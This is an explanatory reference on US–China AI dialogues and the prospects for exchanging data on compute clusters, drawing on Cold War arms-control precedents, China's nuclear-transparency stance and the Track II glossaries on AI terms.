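# US–China AI dialogues and the question of sharing compute data

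## Compute transparency, the kinds of dialogue and a scale for judging them

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence, and since 2019 American and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss its dangers. The two governments held their first official talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed in 2026 after a long gap. That September, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a line of communication for serious AI incidents.

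None of these meetings is publicly known to have led to an exchange of figures on the two countries' large AI computing clusters. Such figures matter because proposals for an international limit on dangerous AI tend to rely on controlling hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that they would bring most existing hardware under control in the same way, by having each state declare what it has when it joins.

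### What compute is, and why a state might declare it

Compute, the field's shorthand for computing power, covers the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centers that house the chips, and the amount of calculation they perform. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one task. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues attribute most of the recent progress in AI to growth in the compute used to train new models.

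Compute transparency means that a state gives information about its AI chips, clusters or large training runs to another state or an international body. A declaration is the state's own formal statement of that information, whether or not anyone checks it. Verification means checking the declaration without relying on the declaring state's word.

Chips are easier for an outsider to observe than models or training methods, though a government that wanted to know how far a rival had got would presumably rather see the models or methods themselves. Outsiders can't photograph either one, because a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model) are a file that someone can copy onto a few drives, and a training method may be some pages of code or an idea in one engineer's head. The textbook chapter *Compute Governance*, from the AI Safety Book, describes compute as physical,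 excludable (a seller can refuse to supply a buyer) and quantifiable, and adds that data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree. Large clusters also draw a great deal of power and need bulky cooling equipment, which analysts can pick out on satellite images.

Outsiders therefore already know quite a lot about who owns frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It assigned about 1.1 million more to China without naming an owner. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of them. A declaration could supply many of the missing locations.

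A government might share compute data with a rival to reduce tension. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that states have sometimes disclosed strategic capabilities on purpose, and that this has sometimes calmed relations, for instance by reducing fear of a surprise attack. A race may also intensify when each side overestimates the other, though they are unsure that disclosure would correct the overestimates. Governments also have reasons to keep their capabilities secret. Still, a chip count gives away fairly little, because a rival can learn from it how large a training run could be but not how to carry one out.

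### What a declaration could contain

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which owners of AI chips or operators of data centers would record which chips they have and where, and update the entry at every sale. A companion registry would list data centers, including some that hold no AI chips but could be converted to use them. One possible cut-off for listing is 1 megawatt (MW) of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that the field uses as a standard unit of compute. They rate both registries as highly feasible within a year. In their scheme the data go to a central regulator, whereas a declaration between states would send the same kind of data abroad, which is a very different step politically.

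A full declaration might have five entries:

- The operator. From a name, a rival could tell a commercial developer from a military laboratory. Its intelligence services, and its sanctions office, would also know where to start.
- The location. For the biggest sites this is hardly a secret. For a site of a few megawatts it may be real news, and an address is also a target.
- The number and type of chips. This entry matters most, because it puts a ceiling on the training that the site can do. It could also embarrass: the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips, and a Chinese list by type would show how many had arrived anyway.
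- The power supply. An honest chip count makes this entry nearly redundant, which is why it is useful. A rival who can estimate a site's power from outside has a rough check on the number of chips.
- Large training runs, with dates, chips used and total operations. A rival would learn roughly when to expect a stronger model, perhaps months before its release. No other entry is as sensitive, and this one is hard to check, since the same chips can spend their time answering users' questions instead.

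### An illustrative calculation

How much follows from the chip count alone? Take, purely as an illustration, a declared cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a large training run lose time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that they achieve 40% of their theoretical rate (their utilisation). Let the run last 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds:

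100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Even with perfect utilisation, the total could not exceed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival who knows only the chip count can therefore set an upper limit on the number of operations that could go into training a model on the cluster in a season. Adding up all of a country's clusters gives a limit for the country, but it overstates what could go into one model because distant clusters are hard to combine in a single training run.

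Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The cluster in the example could exceed the two lower limits within its 90 days, but would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷.

The assumed chip speed matches NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA lists that chip at 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training, but this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Without sparsity the speed halves, according to the University of Tübingen's documentation for its own cluster, to almost exactly 10¹⁵. The H100 is no longer current, and NVIDIA now sells the Rubin, which performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same format without sparsity and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in a coarser 8-bit format. At the same utilisation, a cluster of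 100,000 Rubins would complete 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 16 bits and exceed all four limits.

A chip count alone therefore reveals less than it seems to. Someone who mistook Rubins for H100s would underestimate the cluster's computing rate by a factor of four, or about seventeen if the operator also trained in 8-bit numbers. Power is a more reliable guide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 100 MW and performs 10²⁰ operations per second at best. NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubins performing 1.6 × 10²⁰ in the 16-bit format. A rival who knew only the megawatts would misjudge the 16-bit rate by less than a factor of two.

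The ceiling applies to the number of operations, which is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so a rival who found a count reassuring one year might not find the same count reassuring the next.

### What checking would involve

This arithmetic assumes that the declaration is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported. Inspectors would have to confirm both that declared compute was used as its owner reported and that nobody was using undeclared compute, in known or hidden data centers. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff,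 and intelligence work. States could start on the last three with little preparation. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand someone determined to cheat.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and its cooling plant looks odd on a building of that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10 MW detection threshold is based on one open study, whose image classifier found every data center above that power and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. If a state were actively hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. By the arithmetic above, even 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations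 in 90 days, which exceeds the lower two limits.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Whether a meeting can produce a declaration at all depends on who attends. Diplomats sort talks into tracks.

Track I dialogues are official talks between governments. They are the only kind in which a government can commit itself, either by treaty or, more loosely, by joint statement. Often the governments do neither, and each publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. The two readouts may not match.

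Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and some serving officials, who take part unofficially. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says this lets officials go beyond their talking points and try out an idea before it enters the policy process. However, nothing they say binds their government. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included active and retired officials and military officers, along with think-tank staff.

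Track II talks include no serving officials. The experts and former officials who take part speak for themselves and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Brookings, a Washington think tank, runs a long-standing Track II dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), its scholar Ryan Hass acknowledged that he had met scepticism about such talks both inside and outside government. The argument for these talks is that participants can work on a question early. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the Tsinghua dialogue with exploring issues before the two governments had fully formed their positions. Ideas then need a route into government, such as a private briefing or a memo, and USIP's specialists regard that link as a large part of what makes unofficial talks succeed. Track II talks can lead to official agreements, as they did with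 the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

A Track II group could design every detail of a form for declaring compute, but only governments could exchange the completed forms. For privately owned clusters, governments would first have to get the figures from the companies.

### The disclosure scale

Talks can go well for years without either side learning any figures about the other's compute. This reference compares channels with very different outcomes using its own six-step disclosure scale, which neither government uses. The scale orders outcomes by how far they go towards one state giving another verified information about its compute.

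1. Exchange of views. Each side explains what worries it.
2. Shared vocabulary. The two sides agree on what terms mean. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024, as Brookings (2025) recounted at a public event.
3. Declared principle. Both governments endorse the same rule. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did so for the rule that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions. Neither had to hand over any data.
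4. Notice of incidents. One government informs the other when something has gone seriously wrong with an AI system. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both governments' announcements of a channel for this purpose. An agreement to build a channel falls short of the step, which begins with the first notice.
5. Exchange of compute data. Each government gives the other a declaration with at least some of the five entries above.
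6. Verified compute data. Each government can check what the other declared.

States do not have to take the steps in order. Either government could publish its chip totals tomorrow without a glossary or an incident channel, and a bad enough scare might move both quickly from exchanging views to allowing inspections. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis as a sign that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly under a threat of that size. A higher step is also not always more valuable, since a kept promise about nuclear launches could easily do more for human safety than an accurate list of data centers.

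A dialogue's track matters as well as the step it reaches on the scale. The 2024 glossary counts as shared vocabulary between two groups of experts, but neither government has to use it.

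## Cold War talks that led to exchanged data, and China's record on nuclear transparency

On 18 June 1979, in Vienna, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged signed counts of their own long-range nuclear weapons. In 1986 an American environmental group began recording seismic data near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about how to monitor tests. China has made no comparable exchange with the United States about nuclear weapons, and some of its reasons probably also apply to sharing compute data.

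### What Moscow kept secret before 1979

During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in an agreement in May 1972, the Soviet Union published no official count of its strategic weapons, and the two delegations worked from American figures for both sides. The agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) without specifying it. According to a reference article from EBSCO, each side was presumed to know what the other had. The agreement's protocol capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, so the article is wrong to say that the agreement contained no specific numbers. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator in the next round of talks, explained in secret testimony that the Soviets could build up to their submarine cap by dismantling older ICBMs. The testimony later appeared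 in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

Soviet diplomats knew little more about their own military than the Americans did. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, a Soviet ambassador who had negotiated with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance recalled that the Soviet military hardly spoke to him, and that his own side sometimes asked him to find things out from the Americans. The generals therefore had to give figures to their own foreign ministry before the Soviet Union could declare them.

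Sidney Graybeal, who had served on the joint US–Soviet commission that dealt with compliance, called secrecy a Soviet "national asset" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said the Soviets expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it.

### The SALT II data base

The SALT II treaty limited each side's total, so the two sides had to agree on a starting number. The negotiators settled on figures for 1 November 1978, and each government added its own declaration for the day of signature. The texts, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979), use ten categories. Three, all for ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, were zero for both countries. A fourth, fixed ICBM launchers, had the same figure as the category for all ICBM launchers. The other six are below. MIRVs are multiple warheads on one missile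 that can each hit a different target.

| | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| – with cruise missiles of over 600 km range | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

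The June figures add up to 2,283 launchers and bombers for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet total can't have surprised Washington much, since Warnke had told the senators in November 1977, a year and a half before the signing, that it was about 2,500. He was less accurate about the American total. He first put it at a little under 2,100 and then, after a word from his general counsel, at about 2,150, depending on how many B-52 bombers one counted. The data base gave the Americans a signed Soviet statement of a number they more or less had already, and it settled what both sides would count.

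American satellites had supplied that number, and Soviet satellites could collect the same information about the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides had also verified the 1972 agreement by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and had promised not to interfere with each other's checking. The negotiators had also chosen to limit something satellites could count. According to Graybeal, American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. Unlike a missile, a silo can't be moved into a warehouse.

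Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the two sides agreed to count every missile of a type as having MIRVs if that type had ever been tested with them. Senator John Glenn objected that a missile might release four or five warheads in a test while its mounting had room for 50 or 75, and that a bomber with cruise missiles looked like one without. Vance answered that a military would run a terrible risk by relying on a weapon it had never tested.

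In a written assessment sent to the committee in February 1978, Warnke's agency conceded that some small cheating might go undetected but held that the Americans would discover anything large enough to matter in time to respond. The agency also argued that uncertainty about detection helps deter cheating, because a Soviet official planning to cheat would see a detection chance of slightly under 50% as a high risk, even though American analysts would call it "low confidence".

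Compute has a similar problem, since satellite images can show a large data center but not which chips are inside. A type rule could help here too. If an operator had ever installed the newest chips in one kind of facility, the other government could count every facility of that kind as full of them. The total would be too high, perhaps much too high, and owners of older chips would object, but they could then offer better evidence.

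Such lists go out of date, and the Soviet one did so before the treaty was signed because 32 more ICBM launchers and 16 more submarine launchers acquired MIRVs between November and June. SALT II made the Standing Consultative Commission, on which Graybeal had served, responsible for maintaining the data base. Each side would also tell the commission at least twice a year what it had dismantled. The commission met in private, which Graybeal thought important because either side could raise something odd without outsiders immediately calling it a violation. Under SALT I, the Americans had raised eight such questions and the Soviets several, including one, which Graybeal considered legitimate, about shelters the Americans had put over missile silos.

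The treaty never came into force. According to FAS, President Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering it, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The parties had promised to update the agreed figures on the day the treaty came into force, so that update never came due. Both governments said for some years that they would respect the limits anyway, until President Reagan abandoned them as a standard in May 1986.

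On the disclosure scale, SALT II reached the fifth step, exchange of data, and most of the sixth, verification. Before the exchange, the Americans could already photograph most of what the Soviets declared, which probably explains why the Soviet military tolerated the declaration. A government that declared its AI chips by type would reveal more, since its rival may have no other way to learn the types.

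### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

In the same month that Reagan gave up on the SALT limits, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its senior scientist, the physicist Thomas Cochran, proposed that the two bodies set up and jointly staff seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, dates the proposal to 22 May 1986 and the signing to 28 May.

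Every American president from Eisenhower to Carter sought a complete ban on nuclear tests, and by Cochran's account the main obstacle was verification. Reagan opposed a ban. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes the unreliability of monitoring as both a real cause of distrust and a pretext for delay. The NRDC hoped to remove the pretext by installing monitoring instruments in the ground.

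The project was unofficial only on the American side. Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, got his government's approval within days. On 9 July the Communist Party's Central Committee backed the agreement, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet part, and told the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations (*CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). An American scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives besides science, but thought the experiments were worth doing.

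Private American money paid for most of the project. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations and individuals, and its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated first-year costs at $2.4 million. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the early instruments. The Soviets built the permanent sites, with boreholes 70 to 100 meters deep to escape surface noise. The seismologists reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the first station opened on 9 July, the date of the party's resolution. By the end of August there were three, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometers from the test site.

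These stations did not record Soviet nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the teams to switch off their instruments around each explosion. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments and came back the day after. Travel delays added to the downtime, and over the following weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran saw one benefit in the arrangement, which was that the Soviets, who had never announced their tests before, were now giving a private American group formal advance notice.

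The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to see how well the stations detected them.

The recordings of American tests mattered most because they bore on the American government's accusation that the Soviets were violating a 1974 treaty. The treaty, signed but not yet ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American government estimated Soviet yields from the strength of seismic waves recorded far away. The rock deep under the Kazakh site absorbs less of a wave than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion there looks bigger than one of the same size in Nevada.

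Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, which makes a small error expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the difference in rock adds 0.3. An analyst who ignores the rock will overestimate the yield by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

A legal test of 100 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of 250. The American government could use the Kazakh stations to measure the correction, because a wave from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much strength as one going the other way. It knew the yields of its own tests, so it could compare them with the signals that arrived in Kazakhstan and adjust its estimates of Soviet explosions. Cochran reported that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

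The Nevada half of the project went badly. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the government's preferred method of measuring yields, which uses a cable near the explosion. The Soviets refused, and the administration limited their stay to seven days. They chose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. Cochran was furious that American scientists had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States.

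The project's effect on the official debate is less clear. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited its own work, which it said had persuaded influential moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing, but it was not a neutral judge. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure that autumn. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians can't, though both belong to the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project.

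In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each sent a team to the other's test site to measure an explosion. A June 1990 protocol to the 150-kiloton treaty provided for CORRTEX-type cable measurements and for seismic stations on each other's territory. The NRDC had shown by then that Moscow would accept foreign instruments and that the data were useful, though nobody can know whether the governments would have agreed to these measurements without it. In *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, an interview with Cochran, Hughes names a second verification project that Cochran and Velikhov led, the Black Sea Experiment. American scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser.

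Unofficial talks can produce data before governments do. The Cold War talks produced new measurements, whereas a compute declaration would hand over existing records. The scientists still needed Soviet consent at the highest level, an American export licence and visas. In a similar project on AI, American and Chinese researchers might test a power meter or a chip-counting method at one willing data center in each country. Both governments might tolerate this because it would reveal almost nothing about either country's total compute.

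### China's preference for declaring intentions

China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. Its officials have long argued that openness about intentions and policy matters more than openness about numbers. China has never published the size of its arsenal. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024. The United States has published the size of its own stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads in September 2023.

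American officials reply that a government can drop a promise overnight but needs years to build an arsenal. China answers that openness about numbers favours the stronger side, because a country with few weapons relies on its rival not knowing whether a surprise attack would destroy them all.

The argument is stronger for locations than for totals. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each missile it has found can expect five of a country's 100 missiles to survive if it has found them all, and about 33 if it has found only 70. Publishing the locations would thus be very dangerous for the weaker country. Publishing the total might even protect it, because an attacker that had found 70 missiles and wrongly believed there were no more would expect only three or four to survive. The SALT II data base contained totals and no locations. But an attacker that knows the total also knows how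 many missiles it still has to find, so a small nuclear power may well prefer to keep the total secret.

The United States and China held arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023, their first for several years. The United States asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces, but no exchange of figures followed. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it was holding off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute outside arms control had stopped the talks, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stopped ratification of SALT II. In November 2024 the two presidents nonetheless endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions.

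China does exchange military data on some terms. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited forces near their shared borders and provided for inspections and exchanges of figures. In September 2024 it gave the United States some advance notice before firing an ICBM into the Pacific. The border agreement put equal limits on China and its neighbours, and a launch notice does not reveal how many missiles remain. Beijing seems most resistant where the figures would confirm that it is behind, as it is in AI compute.

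### Private owners and civilian chips

One objection to all these precedents is that governments own missiles, while private companies own most AI clusters. The Soviet foreign ministry had to get its figures from one military, but the American government would have to get them from several competing companies, which may regard the details of their clusters as trade secrets. Chips also have many civilian uses, so counting them reveals much less about their owner's intentions than counting missile silos does. A full declaration would expose much of a country's digital economy to a rival, and scholars cite the fear that monitoring will reveal too much as one reason arms control agreements are rare.

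Private ownership is the weaker half of the objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China both joined in 1997, requires governments to declare commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. Most of these plants make ordinary products, and international inspectors visit some of them under rules that protect business secrets. The civilian uses of chips are a more serious problem. The convention bans chemical weapons, so its inspectors know what to look for, but the United States and China have no agreed limit on AI training that a count of chips could help enforce.

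## Unofficial dialogues and the leaders' agreement to talk, 2019 to 2023

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in private for four years when their presidents agreed, in November 2023, that the two governments should also talk about AI. The best documented of these private talks grew out of a session on AI governance that the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University held at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. The Brookings Institution then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about starting a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described these origins at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

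### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, told the same audience that the organisers had feared an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was improving fast enough to make its riskier uses an urgent worry. The two governments distrusted each other and had little contact on the subject. Meserole and his colleagues also had a theory, taken from nuclear history, that rules tend to emerge between the leading powers and then spread to other countries.

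The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in neutral countries but met online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and held a twelfth in Munich that February.

Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, leads the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, 14 of whom put their names to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Two of the 14 are retired senior colonels, and two more are professors at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, so this Track II dialogue is closer to Track 1.5 than its label implies.

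The organisers agreed at the start to avoid publicity, and they published nothing for several years. Meserole thought this helped. He thought the dinners helped too, because the participants already knew each other when the pandemic forced them online. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, and he considered those on how AI systems fail the most useful. A military that thinks its rival is ignorant of these failures will expect it to rush unsafe systems into service, and may then cut corners itself to keep up. The memos made the rival's supposed ignorance harder to use as an excuse, at least among their readers, but they could not show whether either military was acting on what its experts knew.

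Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the group. The early ones were simple hypotheticals in which an AI-enabled weapon might cause an accident, and she took care that nobody could tell which country was at fault. When the teams later met in person, they played in mixed groups of Americans and Chinese who had to manage a crisis together. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers worried each side most.

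The experts mostly discussed weapons, including how AI systems identify targets, what data they learn from, and how to keep them within international law. By early 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should distinguish between soldiers and civilians and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a point that participants link to the presidents' statement of November 2024.

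### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they lacked common definitions. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in September 2023, recalled that everyone wanted to manage the risks of AI but could not say exactly which risks. Xiao saw an encouraging precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

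The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took the less ambitious approach of each writing its own glossary, drawing heavily on its own government's publications. The American team released its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024. The two sides share a vocabulary only in the weak sense that each can look up what the other means by a word. Neither has adopted the other's meanings.

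The two teams' definitions differ most on autonomous weapons. The American team uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can still override it. The Chinese team quotes a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must be lethal, operate without human control for its entire mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that humans can't predict.

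A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled by its operator is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but a ban on China's "unacceptable" category would not cover it. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* notes that China can therefore support a ban that leaves out the vast majority of the systems any military might want.

The Chinese wording on "meaningful human control" is arguably stricter than the American wording. The Chinese team, which notes that the phrase is not an official military term, wants a human to confirm the decision at critical points, including just before a strike. The American team asks for informed operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An operator might meet all of the American conditions and still launch a weapon that makes its final choice without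 human confirmation.

The two teams also define transparency differently. In its glossary, the American team defines it as how much information people can get about an AI system, from its training data to the reasons for deploying it. The Chinese team also wants people to be able to understand how a system works, but adds that transparency must not harm national interests. Both entries concern AI systems, not what governments tell each other, but an official could easily cite the Chinese condition to refuse a request for a list of data centers.

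One entry, "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", does concern compute, apparently because of a translation problem. The Americans define these systems as groups of robots that coordinate their actions. The Chinese team also covers swarms, but first defines an "artificial intelligence cluster" as a collection of AI computing units under unified control, such as servers with AI processors. The Chinese-language version from Tsinghua CISS uses the same word, *jiqun*, for both a swarm and a computing cluster.

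The Chinese definition comes from a national standard issued in 2022, so a negotiator could start from wording that Beijing has already approved. But the definition would need a lot of work. It has no minimum size, so a handful of servers would qualify, and "unified control" could mean one building or several distant sites run by the same software.

The later additions are mostly about risk. At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine terms the American side defined include "loss of control" and "strategic stability". The American side added one more in January 2026, apparently "dual-use technology", whose examples include "high-end electronics". The American glossary still has no entry for compute, AI chips or data centers.

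### Deniability, and the participants' own doubts

R. David Edelman, a former official on the American team, said on a July 2026 Brookings podcast that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question. Outside experts have that time, and they can explore where policies might overlap while both governments keep what he called "total deniability", which lets officials adopt an idea they like and disown the rest.

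Deniability is more useful for discussing ideas than for sharing data, because a government can deny that it proposed a chip registry but cannot take back an accurate count of its chips once its rival has it.

The unofficial talks are also more closely tied to government than the word "deniability" implies. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series that seems to be separate and began discussing AI around 2018. The American participants met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior official who asked not to be named, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese participants did much the same.

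According to this person, the Chinese side came with broad principles, and the Americans used exercises to make the discussion more practical. In one exercise, a "Green-Land" weapon killed a "Blue-Land" pilot because its algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe Green-Land's explanation unless the country could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. They then drafted standards for testing, including how a country should investigate an accident so that the other would trust the result.

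Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, drew a similar lesson from cybersecurity. He said governments had spent years on norms for responsible behavior online but had no good technical way to check who was following them, and ended up accusing each other.

Participants are fairly open about the limits of their work. Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but said political tension had limited it and new sanctions made each meeting harder. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. The former official interviewed by DefenseScoop assumed somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, but didn't much mind, because a spy's report might reach Beijing faster. The official also remembered a Chinese participant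 suggesting, possibly as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough, since the result might be one dead American.

Almost all the evidence that these talks are useful comes from their participants. The glossaries are an exception, because anyone can read them.

### Company staff in Geneva, 2023

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams were mainly security experts. A different group met in Geneva in July and October 2023. It included scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere on one side, and people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions on the other. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets summarised its report.

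The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The participants discussed the risks of advanced AI, including misinformation and damage to social cohesion, and how to encourage investment in safety research. They also worked on policy proposals that contributed to a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. Further meetings were to cover how to align AI systems with laws and social norms.

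It is unclear how far the governments supported these meetings. Firstpost wrote that American, British and Chinese officials supported them, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* wrote only that the organisers had briefed the officials beforehand. Both rely on the same anonymous negotiator, and the weaker claim, that officials were briefed, is probably the safer one.

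In principle, these participants could say more about compute than retired diplomats could, since AI companies know what hardware they train their models on. But ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, some of China's largest commercial users of AI chips, did not attend. Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. The published summaries contain nothing about sharing figures on chips or training runs, and mention US limits on chip exports only as background.

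### How many dialogues dealt with advanced AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, built a database of unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Prominent scientists met in one of those two and issued joint statements.

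Concordia also put the number of US–China dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more. The two counts cover different sets of countries, so they can't give an exact share, but frontier AI was clearly the subject of very few of the dialogues. Most participants in the AI dialogues were foreign policy and military experts. Concordia found fewer scientists and people from industry, who are the most likely to know how a large cluster works.

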